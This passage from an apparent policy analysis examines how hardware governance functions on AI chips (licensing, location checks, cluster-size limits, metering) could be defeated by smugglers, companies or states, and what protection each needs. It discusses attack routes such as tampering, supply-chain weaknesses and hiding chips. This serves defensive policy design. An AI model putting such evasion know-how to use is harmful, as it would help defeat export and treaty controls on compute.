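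A designer can avoid some of this by separating the functions. Petrie's embedded off-switch has thousands of security blocks that check licences independently, partly because a licence check in firmware has single points of failure. A GPU's hardware fingerprint can also be a second source of evidence for its location. The fingerprinting method in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) works on rented GPUs that don't offer attestation, and doesn't depend on the manufacturer's keys. Someone who had stolen a chip's key would still have to imitate its fingerprint, though the method isn't tamper-proof, since the owner can cut the power or refuse to run the test.

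Baker and colleagues write that researchers, some with small budgets, have repeatedly defeated the features that protect keys and other secrets in commercial chips. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that trusted execution environments, the protected areas in today's processors, also rely on the manufacturer being honest.

*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* argues that the poor record is due to low demand for high security, not a limit of the technology. Better protections have long existed, and Intel removed one of them because it slowed the processor down. The argument is plausible, and a government that made strong protection a condition of export would create the missing demand, though this wouldn't help with chips already sold. Companies also pay little for reports of security flaws. Baker and colleagues found that rewards rarely exceed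 $100,000, even for critical flaws. A flaw that let the example fleet report false locations would be worth about 500 times that in a year, so the public prize CNAS suggests for finding flaws in AI chips looks like good value.

### Two scales of attacker

CNAS's covertly and openly adversarial settings differ in whether the chip's owner minds being caught. CNAS also has a minimally adversarial setting, in which the owner has little reason to cheat. Ansari classifies attackers by what they can do:

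- **Commercial companies** want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties, and mostly look for weaknesses in software. Signed firmware and properly enforced start-up checks can stop most of them in principle.
- **Well-resourced non-state groups** in permissive countries can attack chips physically, but only selected ones.
- **States** have specialised laboratories that can examine and alter almost any chip, though only a few at a time.

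A designer needs both scales, because a state may or may not want to hide its attack. Petrie and Aarne describe how the need for secrecy limits the number of people who can take part. A company that deceives its own government has to limit the secret to a few trusted employees, because any of them could report it, although dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state that secretly violates a treaty might use hundreds of specialists. A state that breaks the treaty openly could have thousands of experts look for a flaw, then exploit it on every chip it has.

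Ansari's standard for states, that an attack should leave evidence, suits secret violations but not open ones. Smuggling is hard to place on either scale because the smugglers are usually small and want to stay hidden, while the buyer may be a large company in a country whose government approves. When the chips cross the border, the setting changes from covertly to openly adversarial, and the attacker may become much better equipped.

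### What tamper evidence and secure enclosures add

Tamper evidence is the easier of the two to provide. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear material, and most data centres already have the cameras. Some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, but breaking the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed would be much harder. Tamper evidence therefore suits metering, where an owner has to alter many chips to hide a lot of work.

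An owner might keep altered chips away from inspectors by reporting them lost or broken. If inspectors accepted such reports for 2% of a fleet of 10,000 chips, the owner could hide 200 chips, worth $3.5 million a year. That is a small gain, but at the same rate an owner of a million chips could hide 20,000. Regulators could prevent most of this by requiring owners to hand over broken chips and by treating a high rate of reported losses as suspicious.

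Where nobody inspects the chip, it needs built-in protection against tampering. A tamper-responsive enclosure has battery-powered sensors in its walls and erases the chip's keys if someone tries to get in. This is enough for the two reporting functions, because a chip without keys can't sign a location reply or an operation count, and the verifier knows that something is wrong when the signed reports stop.

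Erasing a chip's keys may not be enough for the two blocking functions, because the chip might still be able to compute. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to disable the AI chip permanently whenever a rule has to constrain its future use. Petrie and colleagues suggest doing this by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses, which would leave the attacker with a chip that no longer works.

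Such an enclosure is hard to build around an AI chip. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the protected boundary. The machines also need repairs. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, many of them because of faulty hardware. An enclosure around a whole rack could contain spare chips and would be quicker to design, but one successful intrusion would expose every chip inside. False alarms that destroyed 1% of the example fleet each year would also cost $3 million, at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues use for an H100.

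As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne think owners would tolerate extra costs of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if senior leaders were committed to it. For the example fleet, those percentages of rental value come to about $2 million to $4 million, $9 million and $35 million a year, respectively.

Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS-140, an American standard for security hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, though someone did break an older product from one of the same makers. These devices are small security processors, and engineers would have to adapt their enclosures to much hotter AI chips. Petrie and Aarne expect that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost per device. That cost is the most important missing number, because an enclosure that costs $1,000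 per chip to defeat would not deter anyone from faking locations, while one that costs $20,000 would protect even an operating licence for a year.

Ansari thinks enclosures have an advantage over Petrie's separate blocks because a designer can concentrate the defences in one place. Ansari also doubts that such small blocks have room for the protections that smartcards and payment terminals need. But an enclosure is a single point of failure, so using both would be safer than using either alone.

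### Altering chips one at a time, or all at once

Physical attacks become slow and wasteful at scale. If one set of equipment takes a day to alter a chip, it would need 27 years to alter the example fleet of 10,000. Finishing in 100 days would take 100 sets, each with trained staff. If the work ruined one chip in five, the attacker would need 12,500 chips to end up with 10,000. The 2,500 ruined chips would cost $75 million, or $7,500 for each chip that survived. That loss alone is more than a false location is worth in a year, though less than half the value of running without a licence.

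States can avoid this work by inserting a weakness during design, manufacture or packaging, which Ansari considers the more serious threat. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* notes that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip between its manufacture and its delivery.

Suppose a production run has 1.5 million chips, about the lower estimate for H100 shipments in 2024, and a hidden weakness lets all of them run without a licence. If only 1% reach owners who would be refused a licence, the weakness is worth $260 million a year to the owners of those 15,000 chips. A secure enclosure doesn't help, because the weakness was already inside when the manufacturer sealed the enclosure.

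Inspectors need a different method here, because looking for damage is useless and comparing chips with each other shows nothing if they all have the same flaw. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning chips and taking apart a random sample to compare them with an agreed design. If the whole production run is affected, a handful of chips is enough, provided inspectors can recognise the flaw. They would need a larger sample if someone altered only part of the run.

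Recognition is the harder problem. AI chips are extremely complicated and their designs are secret, which is one reason to add a guarantee processor. But Petrie and Aarne warn that someone could divert AI chips before the processor is added. Building the processor into the chip would prevent this but make the processor harder for outsiders to audit. Under a treaty, the states bound by the rules might also help design the hardware, and could add subtle weaknesses that look like ordinary mistakes.

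### What each function needs

The gains in the table are the illustrative ones for the example fleet.

| Function | Use it protects against | Gain from defeat | Likely attacker | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload licensing | Any use of smuggled or unlicensed chips | $173 million a year for an operating licence | Smugglers' customers, possibly with a state's help, who don't need to hide | An enclosure that disables the chip, with a cost per chip above $17,300 for each year of use |
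| Cluster-size limits | Frontier training | $2 million to $174 million a year, depending on the limit and training method; more for a state | A state under a treaty | Protection against state laboratories, especially for devices that connect groups; inspection of connections |
| Location verification | Any use in a forbidden country | $53 million a year with a 30% risk of losing the chips | Smugglers and dishonest resellers | Keys that the chip erases when someone opens it, with a cost per chip above $5,300 for each year of use |
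| Usage metering | Large undeclared training runs | Up to $5 million per run under a reporting rule; $44 million a year under a limit on use; perhaps $2 billion for a state | A company at home, or a state under a treaty | Tamper evidence and random inspections; power checks as well under a treaty |
| Shared root of trust | All of these | At least the largest gain among the functions that use it | The strongest attacker any of them faces | At least as much as the most demanding function |

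The order of the functions changes with the setting, because the same function may face a different attacker or guard a less valuable use.

### Exports to countries where diversion is likely

For exports, workload licensing needs the strongest protection, followed by location verification, cluster-size limits and usage metering. Licensing comes first because defeating it frees the whole chip for any purpose, and each freed chip is valuable by itself. A diverted chip will probably end up where no American inspector can go, so only the cost of the attack protects the licence check. An unlicensed chip would be worth about $52,000 to its owner over three years.

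Protection is useful only up to a point, because the owner could buy a different chip. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024, or $36,000 to $50,000 each. As long as chips without licence checks are available at such prices, few buyers would pay more than that to unlock one, so raising the cost of an attack from $50,000 to $100,000 per chip would achieve very little.

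Others would protect location verification first because it is closest to deployment, now that NVIDIA requires neoclouds abroad to use its tool. Location checks also face less political resistance than licensing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that timing-based checks don't need a kill switch or a backdoor.

The second argument is right that smugglers have no reason to break a licence check yet, since no exported AI chip is known to have one. But if a manufacturer may later add licences through a firmware update, the root of trust that protects location verification today will have to protect them too, and nobody can strengthen the hardware after the sale. The manufacturer should therefore build the root of trust to the standard that licensing needs, even if the chip ships with only location verification.

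CNAS proposes a more gradual approach. The first exported chips would have a simple operating licence in firmware, later ones would be tamper-evident, and eventually they would be fully hardened. The Commerce Department could decide where to allow exports according to how secure each chip is. A weak licence check is still worth having on chips the government would have exported anyway, since it will stop some smugglers, but it would be a mistake to sell chips to riskier buyers because of it.

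Cluster-size limits come third because a smuggler's customer with a few thousand chips can serve users, fine-tune models and run many experiments within the limit. Metering comes last because the owner of a smuggled chip won't send its readings to anyone.

### Domestic reporting of large training runs

When a government only wants companies to report large training runs, metering needs the most protection, but not very much. The attacker is a company that wants to avoid being caught, and it saves at most the cost of the obligations, which was $5 million in the earlier example. Signed firmware, tamper evidence and occasional inspections should be enough. Enclosures that added 5% to the example fleet's costs would cost $9 million a year to prevent a $5 million gain.

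The regulator also has evidence from cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as deployable now, and would build domestic regulation on it and on customer identity checks. The records don't cover companies that own their chips, so a trustworthy meter would add the most on those companies' chips.

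Location verification comes second, because the regulator needs to know which chips are in the data centre. Companies that obtained their chips lawfully have little reason to fake their location. Licensing and cluster-size limits come last, since a reporting rule doesn't forbid the training run. Adding them would make the shared root more valuable to attackers without improving reporting.

### A treaty between rivals that limits frontier training

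Under a treaty, cluster-size limits should get the strongest protection if they are strict, followed by metering, licensing and location verification. Strict limits prevent a forbidden training run, which metering may reveal only after the state has the model. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the speed of outside connections especially promising, because inspectors can enforce them without access to anyone's code.

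A loose limit on the bandwidth between chips gives little protection now that developers can train over slow links. If the treaty sets only a loose limit, metering should be the first priority for protection because it counts operations however the chips are linked.

A strict limit on communication between groups of AI chips needs the strongest protection on the network equipment and the devices that manage encrypted links, along with cameras and frequent inspections of the cables. A few altered devices could bridge the groups, so protecting every chip equally would waste money.

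Metering under a treaty has to withstand a state that cheats secretly. Random inspections make it risky for the state to alter thousands of chips, but it could avoid that risk by exploiting a hidden weakness in their design. The treaty's members therefore have to watch the supply chain at least as carefully as the data centres.

Licensing ranks third only while the treaty holds. During that time every member has valid operating licences and gains nothing by breaking the licence check, although it could still gain from defeating a licence requirement for a particular training run. If a member leaves, the others can stop issuing it licences, and breaking the check becomes worth the full value of that country's chips. Licensing would then need more protection than any other function, against an attacker with thousands of experts and no need for secrecy. Negotiators have to decide in advance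 whether the hardware should only detect violations or also stop a country that leaves from using its chips, which is far more demanding. O'Gara and colleagues also want protection that may have to withstand attacks by states.

Location verification needs the least protection because inspectors can do much of the same job. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start almost immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. However, meters and cluster-size limits cannot prevent cheating with undeclared chips that lack them, so the members would have to track new chips from the factory and search for old ones.

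One function can back up another only if it still works when the other is defeated. Suppose a secret training run has to get past three checks, each with a 50% chance of stopping it. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one stops the run is 87.5%. If all three depend on the same root of trust, and the state has a 50% chance of breaking it, that chance is only 50%. Two moderately secure checks with nothing in common can therefore be better than three very secure checks that share a key.

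### Heim's cautions

Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher who has written widely on governing AI through computing power, has raised several doubts about putting these functions on chips. Ansari collects some of these doubts. One is that the technology isn't ready. A large group of researchers that included Heim called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". In another paper, Heim and colleagues judged that it was not yet possible to verify workloads in detail inside protected areas of chips without seeing the customer's code or data.

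Governance functions would carry other risks even on a perfectly secure chip. Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield warn that intrusive controls could infringe on civil liberties, and that centralising control over computing power could entrench those who already have it. If nobody can defeat a function, people whom a government wrongs can't escape it either. This is a good reason to keep the protected rules few and narrow, and to require several parties to agree before anyone changes them. The objection is weaker for protecting a location check, which reveals only roughly where a chip in a data centre is.

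Baker, Heim and colleagues explain why good security is especially difficult on the AI chip itself. The same chip has to do the computing and check it, so stronger security can slow the chip or delay its release, and customers pay for speed. The manufacturer may also be based in a rival country. If a serious flaw appears after the chips are in use, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have flaws that nobody can repair, although they accept that the existing mechanisms may be secure enough.

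### Layers outside the chip

Their main answer is to have other devices and people check the chips. Only one of their six verification layers is on the chip. Two use separate devices: network taps, which record a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The rest rely mainly on people. Each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a state that had broken every chip's root of trust would still have to deceive the other five layers.

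A separate device can be simpler than an AI chip, and its makers can put security before speed. Both sides of a treaty can inspect its design, and they can replace it without replacing the AI chip. Each side would still have to make sure that the other isn't using it to spy. Baker and colleagues propose limiting how much data the device can send out and having both sides oversee its manufacture.

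The devices have their own weaknesses. A network tap can see all the traffic between chips only if it sits inside some of the fastest and most closely guarded hardware in a data centre, which manufacturers would have to redesign. A tap or a power sensor observes the chip only from outside, with a margin of error, whereas a secure function on the chip could report exactly what ran. And if every AI chip needed its own device, the members would have to build and install millions of them.

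Recording traffic at the edge of a whole cluster is easier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system that logs all data entering and leaving the cluster. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens a second would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, which equipment already on sale can handle. A single server or rack would be enough for a realistic demonstration. At full scale, according to the paper, the main difficulties are likely to be physical security and testing by people who try to defeat the system. So tamper resistance still matters, but for a few devices at the cluster's edge instead of 100,000 chips.

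Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need no new technology. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each person in a secret project has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that someone reports it within a year is about 10% with ten people and 95% with 300. Real colleagues don't decide independently, and a state can threaten their families, so 95% is too high for a dictatorship. But a large secret project is still more likely to be reported than a small one, whatever hardware it uses.

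These outside layers could also be ready before better-protected chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new hardware built into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, which means between late 2030 and late 2034 if manufacturers started at the end of 2026. Ansari thinks that by about 2032, or 2036 on a more hopeful view, chip manufacturing may be too widely spread for a few countries to insist on such hardware. Devices that fit existing chips could arrive sooner, although Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had built a guarantee processor or an embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attacks.

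Safeguards outside the chip, such as network taps and power meters read by inspectors, help least with smuggled chips. They can supplement or replace much of the on-chip protection for metering and cluster-size limits, because an owner who has signed a treaty or has to obey a regulator lets inspectors in. Someone who buys smuggled chips doesn't, so location verification and licensing on those chips have to rely on protection built in at the factory. If money for hardening AI chips is limited, it should go first to the chip models most likely to be smuggled.
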